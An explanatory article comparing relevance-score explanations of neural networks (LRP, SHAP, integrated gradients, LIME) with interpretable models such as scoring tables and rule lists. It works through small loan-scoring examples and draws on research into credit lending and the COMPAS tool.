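# Relevance explanations of neural networks or interpretable models: which serves decision-makers who are not statisticians?

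## Two ways to give reasons for a model's prediction

A predictive model is a computer program that learns from past cases to estimate something unknown about a new one, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a card payment is fraudulent. In many organisations, a person decides how to act on the prediction. That person often knows the business well, has no training in statistics, and wants to know why the model made its prediction. An organisation can provide an explanation in two ways. It can train a complicated model, such as a neural network, and then run a separate procedure that estimates how much each input contributed to the prediction. Or it can use a model short enough for people to read.

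Lending is the usual example. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes an arrangement for banks in which a model recommends approving or refusing a loan, and a loan officer or risk manager makes the final decision. The officer considers circumstances such as a recent job change or a temporary hardship, then accepts or overrides the recommendation. Either way, the officer may have to justify the decision to the applicant.

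### What the loan officer sees

Suppose the bank chose the neural network, which passes its inputs through successive layers of weighted sums. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) built a small one with three layers for a study of lay readers. Its inputs were six facts from an applicant's credit record, and the data came from home-equity credit applications released by the American scoring company FICO. Its output represented the likelihood that the bank would approve a higher credit card limit. One applicant, "Alex", got a score of 31. Next to the score, readers saw a chart with a bar for each input, which pointed one way if the input had raised the score and the other way if it had lowered it.

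The numbers behind such bars are relevance scores, also called attributions. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) describes them as one value per input, which counts for or against a particular decision, or is near zero if the input hardly mattered. Xuan and colleagues computed theirs with SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among the inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also gives one score per input, by passing the network's output backwards through its layers. Researchers developed LRP for images. *Explaining Deep Learning Models for Structured Data using Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Ullah, Rios and colleagues, 2020) applied it to business tables, to explain predictions of card fraud and of which customers were likely to leave a telecoms company.

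A bar chart of this kind can also depend on a reference applicant whom the officer never sees. Some methods measure each input against this applicant, and somebody has to choose who it is. In 2018 Modarres, Louie and colleagues tested two such methods on FICO's data in *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending*. They found that changing the reference could alter an applicant's explanation as much as the applicant's own profile did. The explanations varied less when they took references only from applicants on the border between approval and refusal, but a borderline applicant has no particular meaning for a lender. More natural choices, such as the average applicant or one with no credit history, were not neutral, because the network rated both as high risk.

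Now suppose the bank chose a scoring table. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that searches for short tables with whole-number points. One of the paper's tables has five lines and predicts loan default from FICO's data. The right-hand column below applies it to an invented applicant whose last credit inquiry was five months ago and who has ten satisfactory credit accounts and an external risk estimate of 68.

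| Condition | Points | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Months since last credit inquiry: value missing (coded −8) | −4 | 0 |
| Months since last credit inquiry: 0 or less | +2 | 0 |
| Satisfactory credit accounts: 12 or fewer | +2 | 2 |
| External risk estimate: 70 or lower | +3 | 3 |
| External risk estimate: 79 or lower | +3 | 3 |
| **Score** | | **8** |

A conversion strip turns the score into a risk of default. A score of 5 means a 50.0% risk, 6 means 59.3%, 8 means 75.5% and 10 means 86.8%. The strip follows the formula risk = 1/(1 + e^(−(s − 5)/m)), where s is the score and m is a scaling constant that the algorithm picks. The printed percentages imply an m of about 2.7, so each extra point multiplies the odds of default by nearly one and a half. The officer doesn't need the formula and only has to add up the column of points and find the total on the strip.

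However, the last two lines depend on the external risk estimate, which is itself a consolidated figure from elsewhere and can supply six of the ten points an applicant can collect. The officer can see exactly how the table uses that figure, but not how it was calculated.

### What an explanation is an explanation of

The neural network is a *black-box model*. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies the term both to models too complicated for anyone to follow and to models that their owners keep secret. A secret model may still be simple enough to follow. For example, American courts use COMPAS, a secret commercial tool, to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could read it if the company published it. An *interpretable model* has a form that its designers restricted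 so that users can read how it reaches a prediction, as with the five lines above. A *post-hoc explanation*, such as the bar chart, is an account of a prediction that a separate procedure produces after training. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models rather than post-hoc explanations of black-box models.

Some authors use "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms, while others reserve "explainable" for black-box models with an explanation attached. Two other distinctions matter more to someone reading a model's score.

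One distinction is between local explanations, which concern the output for one case, and global explanations, which concern the model's overall structure. These are the standard terms, used in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025). Alex's bars are local, so they do not show whether the longest bar would also be the longest for the next applicant. To find out, an analyst has to compute bars for many applicants and combine them. The scoring table is global, and the officer gets the local explanation from it by ticking the lines that apply.

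The other distinction is between explaining the model and explaining the world. When people ask why an applicant is a bad risk, they usually want to know what would make this person fail to repay. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) reserves the word "explaining" for answers to causal questions like this one. Relevance scores and scoring tables explain only how a model got from its inputs to its output. If the applicant above had three more satisfactory accounts, the score would drop from 8 to 6 and the predicted risk from 75.5% to 59.3%. That change follows directly from the table, but neither the table nor a bar chart can show whether the extra accounts would make the applicant more likely to repay.

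### What a decision-maker needs an explanation for

A decision-maker here is someone who acts on predictions without training in statistics, such as a loan officer, a fraud analyst or a manager. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues call such people action-takers in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020), which draws on more than a hundred public-sector projects. They distinguish action-takers from the developers who build a model, the senior officials or regulators who authorise it, and the people its predictions affect. Developers want explanations mainly to find bugs, while action-takers have other uses for them.

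The most obvious use of an explanation is to help people decide when to override the model. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of a city that looks for homes with lead hazards, where 5% of homes have them. A model that is right about 30% of the homes it flags does six times better than random inspection but is still wrong about 70% of them. An explanation would be valuable if it helped the inspector see which flags rest on irrelevant facts. But overriding a model can also do harm. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a case in which a model rates an applicant as low risk, with some uncertainty, and the lender refuses the loan anyway. If lenders refuse members of a legally protected group more often in such cases, those members do worse than if the lenders had followed the model. Some lenders can improve on a model, but nobody has a reliable way to identify them in advance.

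Decision-makers also have information that the model lacks, such as the job change. Rudin notes that COMPAS does not account for how serious the current offence is, and that judges are supposed to add this themselves, although many may not know it is missing. To add a fact sensibly, a person has to know that the model has not already counted it and roughly how much weight the other facts carry. The scoring table helps with both. It has no line for employment (though the external estimate might reflect it), and the officer can at least ask whether losing a job is worse than having few satisfactory accounts, which carries a two-point penalty. People are not naturally good at weighing their own information against a model's output. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own information was worth more,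 and too little when it was worth less.

A reader who can see which entries drove a score also knows which ones to check for errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries, and Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of them, over half of all forms will contain a mistake (about 73% if the errors are independent). The model can also contain errors. In the FICO table, a missing inquiry date, coded −8, meets the first two conditions, for a net of minus two points. With that field missing, the applicant above would have a predicted risk of 59.3% instead of 75.5%. The data may justify this, but an officer can notice it and ask why.

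Finally, the officer owes the applicant reasons, which American law requires lenders to give when they refuse credit. Amarasinghe and colleagues distinguish between using an explanation to dispute a decision that rests on wrong data and using it to change something so that the next decision comes out differently. The second use requires reasons the applicant can act on, such as a debt they may be able to pay down, rather than their age.

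### Faithful, understood, useful

An explanation can succeed or fail separately on three points: whether it is true to what the model computes, whether the reader understands it, and whether the reader decides better with it. Researchers call the first property faithfulness, and it requires more than matching the model's outputs. Rudin gives the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that race helped to account for them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in such data, so a stand-in model can reproduce many of the scores by using race even if COMPAS never does. The explanation "The model predicts an arrest because the defendant is black" is therefore easy to understand but may be a false description of the computation.

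Even if Alex's bars are exactly faithful to the network, people may still misunderstand them. Xuan and colleagues showed bars like these to lay readers, who answered 67.6% of questions correctly when the chart contained the answer. When it did not, they recognised only 28.7% of the time that the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation". A typical mistake was to see that an input had lowered the score and conclude that the applicant should increase that input. More faithful bars would not have prevented this mistake, because a bar shows the effect of the input's present value, not what would happen if the value rose.

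Understanding a model does not guarantee better decisions either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 lay participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone got the same predictions, but some also saw the model's internal weights, so their explanation was the model itself and was certain to be faithful. People who saw a model with just two inputs and visible weights were better at guessing what it would predict. They were no better at following it when doing so would have improved their estimates, and in several of the experiments people who could see the weights were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes.

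Official definitions of explainability tend to leave out whether explanations improve decisions. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, collects several. American banking agencies define explainability as how an AI approach "uses inputs to produce outputs", which concerns faithfulness. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority defines it as how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. A bank could meet both definitions without checking whether explanations help its loan officers make better loans.

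Faithfulness, understanding and better decisions call for different kinds of evidence. Researchers can study faithfulness without readers, by proving mathematically what relevance scores can and cannot reveal about a model and by running computer tests of whether the inputs with high scores drive its output. To measure understanding, they ask people questions with known answers, such as what the model will predict for a new case or whether a chart supports a given conclusion. To learn whether explanations improve decisions, they have to record what people decide with and without explanations and compare the results with what turned out to be right. Such studies are easier to control with lay volunteers, but closer to real work with professionals. Satisfaction ratings are easy to collect but cannot replace any of these tests. Accuracy comparisons between black boxes and interpretable models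 do not directly measure faithfulness, understanding or decisions, but they show how much accuracy, if any, an organisation would lose by choosing an interpretable model.

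## How relevance scores are computed

The methods below all start from a trained model and a single applicant, and each produces one number per input. A network with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a lender scores applicants on x₁, the number of open credit accounts, and x₂, the number of years in the current job. The network first computes two intermediate values, called hidden units:

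h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The score is f = h₁ − 2h₂, and a higher score is better. The numbers that multiply the inputs and the hidden units are the network's weights. The function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, sets a unit to zero when its sum is negative. The unit h₁ increases with both accounts and years. The unit h₂ is zero unless the applicant has more accounts than years in the job, in which case the term −2h₂ subtracts two points for each excess account. An applicant with two accounts and one year has h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1, so the score is 3 − 2 = 1.

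### The gradient and gradient times input

The gradient is the slope of the score with respect to each input:

Rᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

Both hidden units are active for this applicant. A small increase in accounts raises h₁ and h₂ equally, so the slope for accounts is 1 − 2 = −1. A longer job raises h₁ and lowers h₂, so the slope for years is 1 + 2 = +3. Gradients drawn over an image make the simplest kind of saliency map.

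A gradient shows how changing an input would change the score, which can differ considerably from how much that input contributed to the score. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, give the example of a photograph of a scooter. Pixels of empty street had large gradients even though they were not evidence of a scooter, because motorbike-like shapes there would have raised the "scooter" score.

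Multiplying each slope by the input's own value gives a different kind of score:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The applicant now gets −2 for accounts and +3 for years, which add up to the score of 1. The idea of multiplying the gradient by the input comes from linear models, which add up weighted inputs. There, the product is exactly the term that each input adds to the sum. Samek, Arras and colleagues use the linear case in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* to set out three requirements for relevance scores. The scores should add up to the output, depend on the case at hand, and have signs that separate evidence for the prediction from evidence against it. The plain gradient does not meet these requirements even in a linear model, where it is just the weight and therefore the same for every applicant.

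The two kinds of score can be almost unrelated. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a standard set of three equations for chaotic motion. Across many forecasts, correlations between the signed gradients and the scores from gradient times input and from LRP ranged from −0.08 to 0.02.

Gradient times input multiplies the whole input by the slope at the applicant's current values, as if the slope stayed the same all the way down to zero. This assumption fails in the loan network, because h₂ switches off once the applicant has no more accounts than years.

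### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP treats the score as a fixed amount to share out. The output unit starts with relevance equal to the score. Each unit then passes its relevance back to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each one contributed. The basic rule is:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) · Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the value of unit j in the lower layer, wⱼₖ is the weight from unit j to unit k in the layer above, and Rₖ is the relevance that unit k has already received.

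In the loan network, the output has relevance 1. Hidden unit h₁ contributed +3 to the output and h₂ contributed −2, so they receive relevances of +3 and −2. Accounts contributed 2 to h₁ and years contributed 1, so they receive +2 and +1 from it. In h₂, accounts contributed 2 and years −1, for a total of 1. Accounts therefore receive 2/1 of h₂'s −2, which is −4, and years receive −1/1 of it, which is +2. In total, accounts receive 2 − 4 = −2 and years receive 1 + 2 = +3.

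The total is 1 at every layer: 1 at the output, 3 − 2 in the middle, and −2 + 3 at the inputs. This property, called conservation, means that the bars on a chart add up to the number beside them. *HiLRP* (2026), which extends LRP to newer image models, treats conservation as the feature that separates a relevance map from a heuristic. But conservation is a weak constraint because it fixes only the sum. Scores of +1 for accounts and 0 for years would also satisfy it.

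The basic rule gives the same answer here as gradient times input because the two are identical in ReLU networks, as Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) note in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*. LRP becomes a distinct method when the analyst changes the rule.

One reason to change it is division by small numbers. An applicant with three accounts and one year has h₁ = 4 and h₂ = 2, which gives a score of exactly 0, and the basic rule would have to divide zero by zero. The epsilon rule adds a small constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum:

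Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / (ε + Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ)) · Rₖ

The constant ε absorbs some relevance, and a larger share where contributions nearly cancel. With ε = 0.1, the applicant with two accounts gets relevance scores of −1.55 and +2.53, which add up to 0.99. The penalty unit h₂ loses about 9% of its relevance as it is passed back to the inputs, and h₁ loses about 3%, because the sum inside h₂ is smaller.

The gamma rule favours positive contributions by enlarging every positive weight by a factor of 1 + γ:

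Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) / Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺)) · Rₖ

The symbol w⁺ stands for the weight if it is positive and for zero otherwise. As γ grows, the rule approaches one that counts only positive contributions:

Rⱼ = Σₖ ((aⱼwⱼₖ)⁺ / Σᵢ (aᵢwᵢₖ)⁺) · Rₖ

This positive-only rule assigns no relevance to h₂ because its contribution to the score was negative. All the relevance goes to h₁, and then to accounts and years in a ratio of two to one. The table shows the results of applying each rule to both layers for the same applicant.

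| Rule | Accounts | Years in job | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | −2 | +3 | 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.1 | −1.55 | +2.53 | 0.99 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | −0.48 | +1.48 | 1 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.5 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | +0.33 | +0.67 | 1 |
| Positive contributions only | +0.67 | +0.33 | 1 |

Every row has the same network and the same applicant, but the accounts count against the applicant, not at all, or in the applicant's favour, depending on a setting the loan officer never sees.

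### Why different layers get different rules

The variety of rules comes from experience with deep image networks. In a network with many layers, the gradient can change erratically between nearly identical inputs, a problem known as shattered gradients. The basic rule follows the gradient, so it produces speckled maps. Using the positive-only rule throughout gives clean maps, but they hardly depend on which answer the analyst wants to explain. When Kohlbrenner and colleagues applied either rule to the whole network for a picture of a cat and a dog, the maps for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" highlighted much the same areas.

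Researchers who used LRP had already begun to combine rules instead. They used the epsilon rule in the layers near the output, the positive-only rule or a similar one in the layers below, and sometimes a "flat" rule at the very bottom that spreads relevance evenly over a unit's inputs. They judged the results by eye until Kohlbrenner and colleagues became the first to measure the effect, by calculating how much of the positive relevance fell inside a box drawn around the object. The combination placed more of it inside the box than a single LRP rule used throughout, and it made the maps for different answers easier to tell apart.

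Samek and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the same pattern. Each LRP step can be read as comparing a unit's inputs with a reference point at which the unit would have little or no relevance to pass on. For the basic rule, this point is the origin, where all inputs are zero. That may be far from any real case, so the comparison brings in irrelevant factors. The epsilon and gamma rules correspond to reference points closer to the actual inputs. On this view, the basic rule suits only the simple functions at the top of a network, while epsilon suits the upper layers generally. Gamma or the positive-only rule suits the lower layers, where many nonlinear steps accumulate and the effect of a single pixel is hard to isolate. The first layer needs its own rules because raw inputs, unlike ReLU outputs, can be negative.

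Much of this reasoning applies poorly to a lender's table. A pixel means little by itself, so little is lost by blurring positive and negative effects over a patch of pixels, but a column such as "years in job" has a meaning, and so does the sign of its score. Samek and colleagues suggest trying the positive-only rule in every hidden layer as a default for an unfamiliar ReLU network, partly because it has nothing to tune. In the loan network, that default hides the only penalty. Higgs and colleagues raise the same objection for forecasting, where opposing influences are often the point of interest. In their comparison, gradient times input had a correlation of 0.95 with the epsilon and gamma rules but only 0.68 with a version that used the positive-only rule in one layer. A lender that has to explain refusals needs the negative scores most, which is a reason to use the epsilon rule in small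 networks of this kind.

### Extending LRP to transformers

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use two operations that do not fit the rules above. One is attention, which mixes information from different words using weights that it computes from the words themselves, so it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. The other is layer normalisation, which rescales a word's internal values by their own mean and spread. *Playing the network backward* (2026) identifies both as places where conservation breaks.

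*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of handling attention. One, proposed by Ali and colleagues in 2022, treats the attention weights and the spread used in normalisation as constants. The remaining computation is linear, so the ordinary rules apply. All the relevance then goes to the information a word passed on, and none to the computation that made the network attend to that word.

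AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. If an attention weight of 0.25 multiplies a value of 4, and the product has relevance 1, the weight and the value get ½ each. Under the earlier method the value would get all of it. AttnLRP then has to pass the weight's half back through softmax, the function that turns raw attention scores into weights that add up to one. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, give its rule as:

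Rᵢ = xᵢ(Rᵢ′ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ′)

Here xᵢ is a raw score, sᵢ the resulting weight, and R′ the relevance that arrives from above. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes the AttnLRP rules as conserving relevance locally, but Arras and colleagues point out that the softmax rule does not conserve it. For example, two raw scores of 1 produce weights of ½ each. If relevance of 1 and 0 arrives, the rule turns it into +½ and −½, and the total drops from 1 to 0. Arras and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that softmax gives a non-zero output even when all its inputs are zero, so the missing relevance belongs to a built-in constant.

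The best way to split products also varies between types of network. In LSTMs, an older type of network for text and time series, Samek and colleagues report that giving all the relevance to the signal worked clearly better than splitting it equally. In transformers, AttnLRP performed better in tests by Achtibat and colleagues.

Later work has found other places where relevance is lost. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that conservation fails in transformers that add word positions at the input if the analyst ignores the relevance of those positions, because some of the relevance belongs to the order of the words. *HiLRP* adds a safeguard because normalisation could otherwise silently erase relevance deep in the network. Researchers also apply the rules to a model's internal parts instead of its inputs. For example, *RelP* (2025) traces which components of a language model produce a behaviour.

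LRP has also become easier to run on new architectures. Lee and Millan Arias wrote rules for 47 elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of for whole layers. These rules covered 99.92% of the 31,465 steps in 15 architectures. An analyst no longer has to write new code for each architecture but still has to choose among rules, and that choice affects the scores.

### Integrated gradients, SHAP and the baseline

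Integrated gradients and SHAP explain the difference between the model's score for a case and its score for a reference case, rather than the score as a whole. The analyst has to choose this reference case, called the baseline x′. With either method, the relevance scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).

Integrated gradients uses the average slope along a straight line from the baseline to the applicant:

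Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant. The method accounts for slopes that change between the two, which addresses the weakness of gradient times input. With a baseline of no accounts and no years, both hidden units are active along the whole line, so the slopes never change and the result is again (−2, +3).

SHAP looks at inputs being added one at a time. It starts from the baseline, switches each input to the applicant's value in turn, and records how much the score moves. The result depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders:

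Rᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs other than i, d is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S have the applicant's values. The factor with the factorials is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before input i.

Two inputs can be added in two orders. If accounts come first, the score moves from 0 to −2, and adding years then raises it to 1. If years come first, the score moves from 0 to 1, and adding accounts leaves it at 1. The effect of accounts is −2 in the first order and 0 in the second, an average of −1. The effect of years is +3 in the first order and +1 in the second, an average of +2.

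An exact calculation needs the score for every group of inputs, which means 64 groups for six inputs and more than a million for twenty. Software therefore usually uses a sample of groups, although a faster exact method exists for models built from decision trees.

The baseline can matter more than the method. The table explains the same score of 1 for the same applicant against three different baselines.

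| Baseline applicant | Baseline's score | Integrated gradients: accounts, years | SHAP: accounts, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accounts, no years | 0 | −2, +3 | −1, +2 |
| No accounts, one year | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| One account, three years | 4 | +0.33, −3.33 | 0, −3 |

One year in the job is an advantage compared with none but a drawback compared with three. Each row is correct for its own comparison, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. But a loan officer who sees "years in job: −3" needs to know that the comparison is with someone who has three years. Modarres and colleagues also found that scores depend on the comparison in real credit data.

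SHAP users often average over many reference applicants instead of choosing one, and must then decide how to fill in the inputs that are not yet switched on. The software can take these values from any of the reference applicants, or only from those who resemble this applicant on the inputs already switched on. Sarpong and Commey describe a dispute over this choice. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour using any reference applicant, because the alternative can give credit to an input merely for being correlated with another. Aas, Jullum and Løland object, with risk management in mind, that this method scores combinations of inputs that never occur in real life. The two approaches agree only if the inputs are independent of one another, which is seldom true of facts about a borrower.

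LRP also has a reference point, although nobody chooses it explicitly. With the basic rule it is zero, and what zero means depends on how the analyst prepared the data. Analysts often subtract the average from every input before training, so that zero stands for the average applicant. Suppose the average is one account and three years, and the analyst rewrites the network for the shifted inputs without changing any applicant's score. The hidden units now contain constant terms, called biases, and the applicant's inputs become +1 and −2. Basic LRP then gives −1 to accounts and −6 to years, and the remaining +8 goes to the biases. An officer would see two negative bars, totaling −7, next to a score of 1.

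### LIME

LIME fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case. It creates variants of the case, runs the black-box model on each, and looks for the simple model g that best reproduces the results:

minimise Σ_z π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here z is a variant, π(z) gives more weight to variants close to the original, and Ω(g) penalises complicated models. If g is linear, its coefficients are the relevance scores. They describe how the model behaves, on average, for cases similar to this one.

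For the loan applicant, LIME could use four variants: the original, one with accounts set to zero, one with years set to zero, and one with both set to zero. The model scores them 1, 1, −2 and 0. With weights of 1, ½, ½ and ¼, and no penalty, the best linear fit gives −0.67 for accounts and +2.33 for years. It predicts 0.78 for the applicant instead of 1, so LIME's scores need not add up to the model's output. Equal weights would give −1 and +2, the same as SHAP with a zero baseline. SHAP can also be calculated as such a regression, with a particular set of weights. LIME's results depend on its weights and, in practice, on which variants it samples. Its advantage is that it needs no access to the model's internals.

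### Why "accounts: −2" is bad advice

Suppose the applicant sees the basic LRP scores, accounts −2 and years +3, and decides to close both accounts. If the accounts lower the network's score by two points, closing them should raise it from 1 to 3. The table shows the network's score when only the number of accounts changes.

| Open accounts | Years in job | Score | LRP for accounts | LRP for years |
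|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | +3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Closing one account raises the applicant's score from 1 to 2, but closing the other as well lowers it back to 1, so closing both does not improve the score.

The arithmetic was correct. The original −2 was the sum of +2 through h₁ and −4 through the penalty unit h₂. Closing both accounts removes that −2, but it also lowers the score for years from +3 to +1, even though the applicant's time in the job hasn't changed. This happens because two of the three points for years came from offsetting part of the penalty, which no longer applies. The advice fails because it assumes that one bar can change while the other stays the same.

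SHAP's score of −1 would also mislead this applicant. It averages the effect of the accounts on someone with no years in the job, which is −2, and on someone with one year, which is 0, but only the 0 applies here.

### What a relevance score leaves out

A relevance score is one input's share of one output, or of the difference between two outputs, under a particular rule and reference point. It leaves out interactions because it has to assign the joint effect of two inputs to one or the other. Some extensions of SHAP also score pairs of inputs. For the loan network with a zero baseline, these give −2 for accounts alone, +1 for years alone and +2 for the combination. This shows the offset, but a model with twenty inputs has 190 pairs, far too many for an officer to read in a chart.

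Relevance scores also don't show the effect of changing an input. The gradient gives this effect for small changes, but the applicant can only close whole accounts. To find the effect of closing two, somebody has to run the model again with the new value.

Finally, an applicant who sees only the score and the two bars cannot tell how the model used the input. A linear model with the formula 3x₂ − x₁ also gives this applicant a score of 1, and the gradient, gradient times input and basic LRP produce the same numbers for it as for the network. In the linear model, though, closing both accounts would raise the score to 3.

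## Interpretable models and the argument for choosing them first

The formula 3x₂ − x₁, which gave the same relevance scores as the loan network, is itself an interpretable model. Anyone who has it can work out that closing an account adds one point for any applicant, without a chart or another run of the model. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that organisations should look for an interpretable model before accepting a black box for high-stakes decisions. Whether that is good advice depends partly on what such models look like and how often an accurate one exists.

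### Weighted sums and curves

Linear regression multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_d·x_d

This suits outcomes that are amounts, such as a price. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as default, logistic regression turns the same sum into a probability:

risk = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

A sum of zero means a risk of 50%. Each extra unit of an input multiplies the odds by e raised to that input's weight, so if missed payments have a weight of 0.7, each one doubles the odds of default.

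The weakness of both models is that every effect has to be a straight line. If age is an input, the sum must change by the same amount for each year of life. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, knows of no model in criminal justice or healthcare where that would be appropriate. The risk of reoffending, for example, falls with age and then levels off. A generalised additive model (GAM) can follow that pattern because it replaces each weight with a curve:

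s = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d)

An analyst can draw each curve as its own chart. The reader finds the applicant's value on every chart and adds up the scores. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, show a GAM for FICO's loan data with 11 such charts. Their software found the model in about three seconds.

A basic GAM uses the same curve for an input whatever the values of the other inputs. In the loan network, the effect of the accounts depended on the years in the job. A GAM cannot reproduce this unless the analyst adds a chart that combines accounts and years, which is harder to read than a chart of one input.

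### Scoring systems

A scoring system is a weighted sum with few inputs and small whole-number weights, like the five-line loan table. People have written such tables by hand for nearly a century. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) gives the example of CHADS₂, which doctors use to estimate the risk of stroke. A panel of experts chose its five lines and their points. An earlier stroke counts for two points and the other four conditions count for one each. The risk rises from 1.9% at a score of 0 to 18.2% at 6.

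Fitting a logistic regression and rounding its weights, the obvious way to get a scoring table from data, can badly distort the scores. Suppose three minor warning signs have weights of 0.4 each and a major one has a weight of 1.4. Rounding turns each 0.4 into 0 and the 1.4 into 1. A borrower with all three minor signs has more than three times the odds of default of a borrower with none, but both score zero. Ustun and Rudin found that rounding and rescaling can spoil a table's calibration, which is the agreement between the risks in the table and how often the outcome happens.

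Their algorithm, RiskSLIM, searches among whole-number tables from the start. It looks for the points that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−yᵢsᵢ)) + λ · (number of lines)

n is the number of past cases, sᵢ is the score of case i, and yᵢ is +1 if the outcome happened and −1 if it did not. The first part is small when the people for whom the outcome happened have high scores. The second part adds a penalty λ for every line in the table, so a line stays only if it improves the fit by more than λ.

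The search is hard because 20 candidate inputs, each with a whole number of points from −5 to 5, allow about 670 billion billion possible tables. RiskSLIM discards whole groups of tables at once when it can prove that none is better than the best found so far. In a test with 20 inputs and 50,000 artificial cases, it found a good table in nine minutes and the best one in just under four hours, though many real datasets take only minutes. The later FasterRisk algorithm, by Liu and colleagues, is designed to produce many nearly optimal tables, rather than the single best one, within minutes on a small personal computer.

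If an analyst has proof that a five-line table is the best possible and it still predicts badly, the analyst knows that the cause is the five-line limit rather than a poor search, and can allow a sixth line.

Rudin shows a RiskSLIM table for the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. Each of three conditions about earlier arrests adds one point, an age of 18 to 24 adds one, and an age of 40 or more subtracts one. A 22-year-old who meets all three arrest conditions scores 4, for a risk of 95.3%, while a 45-year-old with the same record scores 2, for a risk of 73.1%.

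### Rule lists

A rule list needs no arithmetic. The reader goes down the list and stops at the first condition that fits. The list below comes from *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017). The CORELS algorithm produced it from data on 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who had received a COMPAS score before trial.

1. If the person is 18–20 years old and male, predict an arrest within two years.
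2. Otherwise, if the person is 21–23 and has 2–3 prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A 22-year-old man with three prior offences is too old for line 1 but meets both conditions in line 2, so the list predicts an arrest. At 24, with the same record, he would reach line 4 and the list would predict no arrest. The list also predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record, but not for a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences. A judge could discover this within a minute and object to it.

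CORELS chooses the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ · (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth having only if it raises accuracy on the training data by at least one percentage point. In other words, the analyst is willing to give up one point of training accuracy to save one rule. (RiskSLIM measures fit in a different unit, so there a λ of 0.01 does not mean one point of accuracy.)

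The penalty also speeds up the search. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 34% of cases, for a total of 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. The program then considers lists whose first two rules already misclassify 36% of all cases. Later rules cannot correct those mistakes, because each person leaves the list at the first rule that fits. Any such list therefore has a total of at least 0.36 + 0.02 = 0.38, so the program can skip them all. CORELS usually finds the best list in seconds and proves within about ten minutes that no other list has a lower total.

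A list can be optimal on one set of data without being the only reasonable one. Angelino and colleagues ran the search ten times with λ = 0.005, each time holding back a different tenth of the data. The resulting lists followed two patterns, one of which had an extra rule that predicted an arrest for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences, so a 24-year-old with three prior offences would get opposite predictions. On test data, the lists were about as accurate as COMPAS (66.5% against 66.0%).

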